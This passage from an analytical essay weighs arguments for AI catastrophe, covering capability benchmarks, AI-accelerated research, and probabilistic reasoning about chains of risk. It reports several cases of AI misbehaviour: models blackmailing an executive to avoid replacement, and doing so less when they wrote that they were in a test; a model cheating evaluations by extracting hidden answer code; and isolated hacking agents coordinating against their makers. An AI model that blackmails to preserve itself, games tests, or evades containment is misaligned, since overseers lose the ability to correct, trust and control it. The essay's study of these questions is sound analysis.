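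That figure is very rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because METR has few very long tasks and has often guessed how long an expert would need for them instead of timing one. METR's tests are also starting to become so easy that they can't separate good models from the best ones. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

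Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, combines many tests into a single index and estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI calculates a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Each doubling of METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success has corresponded to a rise of about five points. At Epoch's rate, the horizon would grow about sevenfold in a year.

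ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored less than 1 per cent. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing models, but the difference between the two scores shows how much performance depends on the software around a model.

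The writer and technologist Ramez Naam thinks such tests are badly misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the results with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their employees' real work.

| Tasks | Success rate | Time a person would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | About 12 hours |
| METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview | 80% | About 4 hours |
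| Research work at OpenAI | 46% | 2 to 4 hours |
| Research work at OpenAI, as adjusted by Naam | 80% | About 16 minutes |
| Research work at Google | 80% | About 9 minutes |

Requiring 80 per cent success instead of about 50 per cent makes a large difference. An assistant that fails half the time is useful if someone can check its work quickly, but few people would let it do anything important unsupervised.

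Naam calculates that the tests overstate real task lengths by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Some of that gap arises because METR bases its times on a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Even if the full factor of ten applied, the tests would still overstate task lengths by a factor of three or four.

At Epoch's rate of progress, even a 33-fold gap would close in less than two years. Naam doubts that performance on real work will improve that fast, because OpenAI's 80 per cent figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had expected. But the success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours has doubled since March, from 23 to 46 per cent. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the models improved. If they began giving them harder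 ones, the success rates would understate the progress.

There is therefore some evidence for the first step of the basic argument, that people can build superintelligent systems. Machines now complete pieces of expert work that no machine could do a few years ago. But a superintelligence would have to beat the best people at almost everything, and we can only extrapolate to that from current results. Newport thinks that making language models larger will never be enough. These results don't refute him, because scores can rise even while an essential ingredient is missing. But in that case progress should stall at some point, and so far it hasn't.

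### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, looked for signs of one in the record from 2023 to 2025 and found none. He concluded that researchers had not observed any of the three things the argument for catastrophe depends on: sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix.

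El Louadi argues against an intelligence explosion on the grounds, among other things, that human researchers had come up with every major advance in the design of AI systems, and that performance had risen smoothly with computing power, without the upward bend that self-improvement should produce. Companies were also spending more for smaller gains. Yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

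The MMLU figures are weak evidence, because nobody can score more than 100 per cent. A student who improves from 50 to 66 in one year can't repeat that gain three more times. But El Louadi made a good point about the upward bend, because he told readers what would count against him.

Less than a year later there were signs of a bend. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research work, though it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff at the company examined data on its unreleased models and interviewed its researchers. METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

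Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a figure quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

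In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated a far larger effect on their own work, with AI making them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company as a whole could be moving only twice as fast. For example, if AI sped up 55 per cent of the work 12 times and didn't speed up the other 45 per cent, the whole job would take about half as long as before.

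Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the details could help other companies go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That reason is plausible, but the public still has to trust METR. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which is a point in its favour.

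There are other reasons for caution. METR pointed out that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also said that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam thinks that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI.

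Mowshowitz draws the most alarming conclusion, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He grants that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

Whether a speed-up becomes an explosion depends on how quickly new discoveries get harder. Suppose each improvement doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months. If each improvement requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second will take 9 months and the third less than 7. In theory, an endless series of improvements would fit into four years. But if each requires three times as much work, the second will take 18 months and the third 27, so progress will slow down even though AI keeps making research faster.

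If METR is right about the cause of the acceleration, AI has recently been speeding up research at Anthropic faster than discoveries have been getting harder. Nobody knows how long that will last. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

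*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. Almost none discussed bottlenecks such as the chips, data centres, money and politics on which AI depends. In one exception, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that growth in machine intelligence would run into physical limits and falling research productivity. This is a fair criticism of the academic debate, but Bareis and his colleagues searched for papers in September 2024 and left out books and blogs, where much of the debate takes place. Their review also can't show whether AI sped up research in 2026.

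El Louadi's claim about human ideas has held up better than his claim about the curve. OpenAI's researchers told the company that people had come up with most of the key ideas behind its recent models, though one said an AI agent had suggested important ones. The agents are also unreliable at some tasks. iXBT reports that they succeeded in 79 per cent of cases when monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent when writing code for the systems that run the models. One researcher said he was better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but he wasn't at all sure this would last.

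AI that speeds up AI research is therefore no longer hypothetical, while AI that improves itself without people still is.

### Do AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend?

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model. In 100 trials per model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him 96 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80 per cent of the time.

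Sceptics can fairly call this contrived. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement and knew of no similar case in real use. A model might also have responded as if the scenario were a story in which blackmail was the obvious next event.

The researchers tried to check this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the trials where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. What a model writes may not reveal how it reaches a decision, but if the blackmail were only play-acting, we should expect more of it when the model wrote that it was in a test. The difference also makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

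Models have also misbehaved when no one was trying to provoke them. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model exploited faults in the tests or used methods that the instructions ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it noted that how instructions are worded can also affect how often a model cheats.

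Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, has a less worrying explanation for such behaviour. His example, in Georgia Tech's summary of his research, is an AI system that learned to go round in circles in a boat-racing video game because this scored more points than winning the race. Mueller blames a mistake in how its makers set up the rewards. He says that people find similar loopholes in regulations all the time and that, when a machine goes wrong, "computer scientists can reprogram it to fix the problem".

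Mueller's paper, *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*, appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that can match people across a wide range of tasks. According to the abstract, printed in Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, he thinks the fear of AGI rests on three fallacies: that machine intelligence can become general without limit, that machines have goals and a wish to survive, and that greater intelligence would bring unlimited physical power.

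The objection to unlimited power is strong against anyone who assumes that a clever machine can do anything, but the objection about goals is weaker. The boat's makers intended it to win races and it collected points instead. That is misalignment in the sense that matters here, whether or not the boat wanted anything in the way a person does. El Louadi likewise treats flattery by chatbots as excessive deference, the opposite of what the warnings predict. But a chatbot that flatters people when its makers want it to tell the truth is also pursuing high scores instead of the truthfulness they were meant to reward.

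Mueller's claim that engineers can fix these faults matters more, and there is some evidence for it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert rule-breaking in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in OpenAI's o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent in its smaller o4-mini. But the training also made the models more likely to recognise that they were being tested. Because models behave better when they recognise a test, some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

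Today's systems sometimes pursue aims that their makers did not intend, so there is now some evidence for the third step of the argument. But pursuing a high score during one task is very different from holding a goal for years and making plans to protect it. Nobody has shown whether a superintelligence would do the latter.

### How much does the Hugging Face attack show?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did real damage outside a laboratory. The journalist Jesse Singal writes in *Will AI Kill You?* that OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and coordinated in ways the company had never anticipated. They also attacked OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it.

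METR investigated afterwards and described agents that were persistent and inventive. In one case, an agent asked another to sacrifice itself for the task. OpenAI severely restricted METR's access, so METR could report only part of what happened. Singal sees the attack as a small example of what people who fear superintelligence have long predicted, a machine that does harm without malice because it pursues its task and ignores everything else.

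Newport blames negligence, and compares what OpenAI did to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on to a motorway in the hope that one would win a navigation contest. He points out that millions of software developers use AI agents with few problems.

Both explanations can be partly right. If a man leaves his gate open and his dog bites the postman, the man was careless, but the open gate doesn't explain why the dog bit. Newport could answer that these agents were taking a hacking test, so it is hardly surprising that they hacked something.

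An example with invented figures shows why the same attack can worry one person much more than another. The worrying explanation of the attack is that training agents to succeed tends to produce systems that override human limits, and that this gets more dangerous as the systems become more capable. The rival explanation is ordinary carelessness. Suppose that two people each gave the worrying explanation a 20 per cent chance before July.

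A sceptic describes the event as "badly contained hacking agents attacked another company". He thinks this had a 90 per cent chance of happening if the worrying explanation is true and an 80 per cent chance if it is false. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so the probability he gives the worrying explanation rises from 20 per cent to 22 per cent.

In his colleague's description of the event, "hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to work together against their makers' wishes". She thinks this had a 30 per cent chance of happening if the worrying explanation is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. That likelihood ratio of 3 raises her probability for the worrying explanation from 20 per cent to 43 per cent.

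Neither figure is a probability of catastrophe. Suppose both think catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance if the worrying explanation is true and a 1 per cent chance if it is false. Before July, both would have put the overall chance at 2.8 per cent. Afterwards, the sceptic would put it at 3.0 per cent and his colleague at 4.9 per cent.

Her description is generally better, because leaving out details means ignoring evidence. But the details should change his mind only if they are more likely under one explanation than the other. If he thinks any group of agents with a hard task and a way to exchange messages would start to cooperate, the coordination shouldn't worry him much. They could test the two explanations by giving a similar task to agents in a well-built enclosure, without encouraging them to attack anything. If the agents still kept looking for a way out, carelessness would be a poor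 explanation.

### What has nobody observed?

No AI system has caused an existential catastrophe or permanently escaped human control. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

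El Louadi thinks sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future. But for almost all of that time no machine could do AI research, so there would have been no explosion whether or not Good was right. The few years in which machines have been able to help with that research are a much better test.

Kraus (2025) reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and argued that it had not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system could defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The evidence from 2026 bears on some of these questions much more than on others.

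Kraus's main hope for alignment is that AI systems will help researchers make later systems safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI capable of solving alignment would be too dangerous to trust. Faster research at Anthropic gives some support to both sides, because systems that can speed up capabilities research may also speed up safety research, and nobody knows which will benefit more.

There is almost no direct evidence about whether a misaligned superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus objects that intelligence isn't the same as power. A superintelligence might still need slow experiments to develop new weapons, and it might face billions of other capable AI agents as well as billions of people. The July attack showed that AI agents can work together against their makers'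 wishes, which makes those other agents a less reliable defence, but breaking into a company's computers is far easier than defeating humanity.

The easiest of Kraus's questions to study now is what will happen before superintelligence. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable that can solve the Riemann Hypothesis. Its makers do no serious safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and intelligence agencies that detect Sable's cyberattacks blame human hackers. Kraus found such a passive world implausible. People were less passive in 2026 than in the story, since OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training runs and the public became alarmed. Yet OpenAI failed to notice that its agents were attacking another company, and Anthropic was still making faster progress in October than a year earlier.

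## How should a chain of hypothetical steps be judged?

Judging the argument for catastrophe requires reasoning about steps that nobody has observed. Pinker attacked this way of reasoning in the 2023 statement that Marginal Revolution quoted. He said that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and keep adding dubious ones, which "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals".

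He is right about the arithmetic. If a conclusion needs ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is only about 35 per cent. But that figure is only as reliable as the list of steps and the probabilities assigned to them.

### From "if" to "then"

In the early 2000s many ethicists were debating nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, which some people expected to bring better brains and endless lives. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) accused both the enthusiasts and their opponents of beginning a sentence with something that might be possible and ending it with a problem that needed attention now, as if the possibility had become inevitable along the way. He called this "foreshortening the conditional".

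Nordmann's best example is immortality. If doctors could stop people ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is already an accomplice to murder. Nordmann also thought that ethical concern was limited, and that if people directed it at incredible futures, they would neglect the technologies already changing the world. Jack Stilgoe made much the same complaint in 2026 about planning around "a future fantasy".

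Nordmann distrusted trend lines too. According to the minutes of one workshop, paralysed patients with electrodes in their brains could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, about five letters, four years later. At that rate, they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to transmitting thoughts. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had produced 62 words a minute through brain implants, against about 160 in ordinary conversation. The workshop's date was wrong, but this result makes its projection more reasonable than it had seemed. Nordmann was right that the trend did not lead to transmitting thoughts, because the implants picked up the woman's attempts to move her mouth.

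He thought people had handled global warming better. They first asked whether the trend was real and then whether they could stop it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. He advises examining the "if" by looking at what researchers are doing now.

That advice counts less against the warning about superintelligence than it did in 2007. Nordmann criticised Nick Bostrom for arguing that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050 because nobody could be sure it wouldn't arrive. He thought Bostrom was treating uncertainty as even odds. But a possibility can deserve consideration at much lower odds, and companies are now trying to build human-level AI.

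The artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, similarly complains that Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world without explaining how it would come to exist. This is a little unfair, since Bostrom's book has a chapter on possible routes to superintelligence, but it is a good complaint against anyone who says "when superintelligence arrives" without arguing that it will.

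In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists avoided speculative topics, scientists would have no ethical guidance about where their research should go. She called speculation a red herring and said people should concentrate on what is most valuable, which can mean preparing for an unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. She also noted that people judge an outcome's likelihood partly by how much they want it, so a rule against implausible topics would be hard to apply fairly.

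Roache is right that someone has to think about a technology before it exists, but people still need a way to decide which imagined outcomes deserve their time.

### Telling the opposite story

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) worked out two tests for what he calls mere possibility arguments, which are arguments that people should or shouldn't do something only because it *can* lead to a certain result.

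Such arguments aren't always bad. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and puts it to his head for fun, "it could be loaded" is reason enough to stop him, even if nobody has any grounds for thinking it is. He loses nothing by putting it down. But almost any action could start a war through some chain of events, so people can make the same argument against almost anything.

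Hansson's test of alternative effects is whether the same technology could just as plausibly lead to an opposite result that matters at least as much. If so, the mere possibility of harm is no reason to stop. His test of alternative causes is whether the harm is just as plausible without the technology. The fear that nanotechnology will widen the gap between rich and poor fails this test, because almost any useful invention might do that.

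A 2026 essay in Persuasion, written in reply to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty banning superintelligence, applies something very like the test of alternative effects to AI. The essayist tells readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and notice how much more plausible the argument becomes. AI might help someone design a deadly virus, but it might also help others design a vaccine, perhaps a universal one. It could also help against asteroids, climate change and mass starvation.

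This is a good answer to anyone who says only that AI *could* destroy humanity, but a weaker one to someone who gives reasons, because Hansson's test works only if the opposite outcome is at least as plausible. Swapping one verb for another doesn't strengthen the essayist's case, which depends on the reasons the essay goes on to give for thinking the danger unreal, such as that almost every process of improvement eventually levels off.

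The two outcomes also differ in how much they can change our chances of survival, because AI can save humanity only from dangers that would exist without it. Suppose all other dangers together have a 2 per cent chance of destroying humanity this century. A machine that removed them all would raise our chances of survival by 2 percentage points. If the machine itself had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, building it would make survival less likely, while at 0.1 per cent it would make survival more likely. The order of events also matters, since a machine that cured every disease in 2030 would not make up for killing everyone in 2035.

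Speed matters as well. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, after trials, and the virus spread in the meantime. A universal vaccine made before the attack would avoid this delay.

The test of alternative causes supports the warnings about losing control. The *Persuasion* essayist points out that engineered viruses are a danger even without AI, but people can lose control to superintelligent machines only if somebody builds them. The benefits may not need superintelligence. Hansson similarly argues that cheap desalination is a poor argument for nanotechnology in particular, because some other technology might provide it first. If narrower AI systems can design vaccines, the hope of vaccines is a reason to allow some AI research, but it isn't a reason to build a superintelligence.

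### Why details are convincing

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment about a woman called Linda. They told 142 students that she was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination. Then they asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second answer. It can't be more likely than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

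Professional forecasters made this mistake too. At a 1982 conference, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of them for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the first question and 0.47 per cent for the second. Adding a condition can never make an event more probable, but the invasion made the story easier to believe because it gave a reason for the suspension.

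Some readers find *AI 2027* convincing partly because each event in it gives a reason for the next. But a story with ten such events, each with a 70 per cent chance given the earlier ones, has a less than 3 per cent chance of happening in full, even though no single event looks doubtful. Optimistic stories have the same weakness, since a future in which AI cures cancer, makes everyone rich and leaves elected governments in charge also needs several things to happen together.

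A general claim can still be much more probable than any story that illustrates it. If there were thirty mutually exclusive ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 1 per cent chance, a critic could fairly call every one of them far-fetched, but the chance of catastrophe would be 30 per cent.

Tversky and Kahneman found a partial remedy. They asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. Sixty-five per cent of people gave a higher figure for the second group, but only 25 per cent did when asked how many men out of 100 were in each group. So it may help to ask in how many of 100 possible futures a story would come true.

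### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the danger without describing a particular scenario. The report, which he first released in April 2021 as an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divides the danger into six premises about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

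| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan and act, at a price they can afford | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
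| This grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported the result as about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Raising the first five figures to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent would be enough to double the total, without a dramatic change of mind about any one premise.

The table also helps to locate the disagreement. Someone who is now certain of the first two premises, that people can and will build such systems, but keeps Carlsmith's other figures gets a risk of about 10 per cent, only double his estimate. The premises about alignment and control make a much larger difference.

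Carlsmith's 5 per cent covers only the danger from power-seeking AI. It would exclude, for instance, a plague that terrorists made using AI. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a reader warned that a narrow definition can leave risks out of an estimate and give people a false sense of security.

### When multiplication misleads

Whether anyone should trust such personal figures is a separate question. Even sensible figures can produce a misleading total.

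In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him an even chance at each, which made his overall chance about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. That doesn't prove the figure wrong, because things with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. But the method was suspect, because a candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fourth should be better than even.

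Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He argued that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. People don't raise the probabilities of later stages enough after assuming the earlier ones have happened, they hesitate to assign probabilities close to 100 per cent, and they forget that the event could happen another way.

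The trick can make even everyday events look unlikely. To get to work on Monday, a woman has to hear her alarm, get up, find her keys, catch a bus and so on. If ten such steps each had a 90 per cent chance of success, she would have a 35 per cent chance of arriving. She arrives nearly every Monday because most of the steps are closer to 99 per cent, and she can take a taxi if she misses the bus. Pinker's complaint about long chains should be checked in the same way, because the number of steps depends partly on who counts them.

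Carlsmith avoided the crudest form of this mistake by estimating each premise's probability on the assumption that the earlier premises were true. This is hard to do well because it requires reasoning about unfamiliar conditions. For the fifth premise, he had to imagine a world in which misaligned machines were already seeking power, and judge humanity's chances there.

Connections between steps can also make a catastrophe less likely. If the first machines that seek power fail and frighten governments into acting, the truth of the fourth premise makes the fifth less likely. Lowering the fifth premise's probability from 40 to 10 per cent would reduce Carlsmith's total from 5.1 to 1.3 per cent.

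Carlsmith asks what has to happen for humanity to suffer a catastrophe. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, says he would instead ask what has to happen for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thinks Carlsmith's framing may push risk estimates down. He also mentions Nate Soares's similar worry that it may be more natural to list separate ways for things to go wrong than steps that must all occur.

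Someone who is unsure about everything will get very different estimates depending on whether she lists the steps needed for disaster or the steps needed for safety. If she gives each step an even chance, the risk is 1.6 per cent when disaster requires six steps, but 98.4 per cent when safety does.

### Looking for the weak link

Examining the steps is more useful than counting them. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace looks for gaps in a three-step version of the argument: superhuman systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad, and so the future will probably be bad.

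The word "goal" may change meaning between steps of the argument. A thermostat pursues a goal weakly. At the other extreme, Grace imagines a machine that would build a vast mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Companies want systems that get things done, so there is reason to expect those systems to pursue goals to some degree. But companies have less reason to want the extreme kind, especially if such machines keep causing trouble. The first step might therefore be true only of mild goal-seeking, and the second only of the extreme kind. The argument would then fail even though each step was true in its own sense, and multiplying the steps' probabilities would not reveal the problem.

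Another gap concerns how closely a machine's values must match ours. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out one of them, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a terrible future. Grace replies that a face without a nose looks terrible too, but AI systems that learn from photographs hardly ever leave it out. This suggests that a machine can learn our values, but it is less reassuring about whether the machine will act on them, since even a con man understands honesty well enough to imitate it. Grace recognises this danger and says that a system only pretending to share its trainers' goals could have almost any values.

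For each gap, she describes what the world might look like if that gap mattered, so readers can compare the description with what happens. For example, if mild goal-seeking is good enough for business, some AI systems would try to make Walmart as profitable as possible without any sign of seeking control over everything else.

### Survival stories

People who call the path to disaster speculative seldom have to describe the path to safety. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask them to do so. The three philosophers discuss four ways for humanity to survive:

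- **Technical plateau:** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. The difficulty is that progress has been fast and companies are spending heavily to continue it.
- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans the research. Everyone would have to agree, although each country and company would gain by continuing.
- **Alignment:** Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. But they might still compete with people for resources, or resist human control.
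- **Oversight:** People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, and small risks add up over time.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues give each story a chance of success, assuming the earlier ones have failed, then multiply the chances of failure. The table shows some of their examples. The last row is a loose translation of Carlsmith's 2021 figures into the same form, without his sixth premise.

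| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Mainly trusts alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Mainly trusts a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |
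| Carlsmith | 35% | 20% | 74% | 60% | 5.4% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is overconfident and that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". For example, someone who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that one of the two plateaus will prevent catastrophe can keep the risk below 5 per cent only by giving alignment and oversight together more than a 75 per cent chance of preventing it if both plateaus fail.

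As the last row suggests, the arithmetic is the same as before. On both approaches, we survive if any one of several things goes right. But the new question is harder to avoid, because a sceptic who doubts each step towards disaster now has to say which escape she is relying on, and how much.

The stories may also fail together. Someone who thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right would give each story a 50 per cent chance overall, as the moderate optimist does. But she would put the chance of destruction at about 33 per cent instead of 6.25 per cent, because if the pessimist is right, all four stories are likely to fail.

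Cappelen and colleagues admit that there may be other survival stories. Adding a fifth with a 50% chance of success would halve every figure in the last column. An optimist could keep inventing stories until the risk almost vanished, which would be the multiple-stage fallacy again.

Their time frame of a few thousand years also makes oversight look harder. A safeguard with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year has a 95 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000. Their figures therefore aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, which only cover the period to 2070. A critic could add that people will improve their safeguards over the centuries. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI will keep gaining new abilities, and that safety will sometimes lag behind.

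A more serious objection is that the method can produce a high risk estimate for almost any imagined technology. To survive self-replicating nanorobots, humanity would also need a scientific barrier, a ban, harmless robots or a reliable defence. Assigning each a 10 per cent probability would give the same 66 per cent chance of destruction. Almost nobody would accept that figure, because there is good reason to think a scientific barrier will hold for a long time. So the stories help organise evidence, but they can't replace it.

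To show how hard a ban would be, Cappelen and colleagues quote Dario Amodei saying that there was no emergency, only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". By November 2026, after their paper came out, he was asking for the American government to have the power to halt development. That makes a ban somewhat more likely, but he wanted a temporary halt, and the ban in their story has to last for millennia.

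### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast gives the chance that something will happen. A scenario describes one way it might happen, so that people can look for missing steps and work out how they would respond.

In July 2004 American officials rehearsed their response to Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. Nobody was predicting that particular storm. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later and killed fewer than 2,000, but officials had to rescue stranded residents and shelter huge numbers of evacuees, as they had in the exercise. It would therefore have been a mistake to dismiss the exercise because Pam's details were improbable.

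*AI 2027* is harder to classify because its creators presented it as their best guess about the future, so it is fair to judge them on their dates, as Pinker did. But they also wrote two different endings, and the biological attack in one of them illustrates how people could lose rather than predicting what will happen in mid-2030.

Nordmann's *(Im)Plausibility2* describes a difficulty with any scenario. Readers judge what would be plausible in an imagined world that is itself only more or less plausible. A reader might give the story's version of 2029 a 10 per cent chance, and its events of 2030 an 80 per cent chance if that version came true. She should then give the two together a chance of 8 per cent, however natural the events of 2030 seem by the time she reaches them.

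People who take a scenario seriously can also misread it by preparing for that scenario alone. In 2005, Hansson warned about several fallacies, including considering only the possibilities someone has already described. A government that guarded against a secret biological attack could still gradually lose control as companies and armies handed more decisions to machines.

Far-fetched scenarios can also divert attention from more urgent issues. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, accepts them in basic moral philosophy when the theory being tested is supposed to hold even in extreme circumstances. He finds them harder to justify in applied ethics because of this distraction. By that standard, *AI 2027* is most useful when it helps someone make a decision they face soon, such as how closely a company should watch AI systems that do its research.

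Scenario writers could prevent some of this confusion by giving two probabilities, one for the story as told and one for the general outcome it illustrates. Even someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in three would put the chance of the darker ending of *AI 2027*, exactly as told, close to zero.

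## Do the probabilities people give for catastrophe mean anything?

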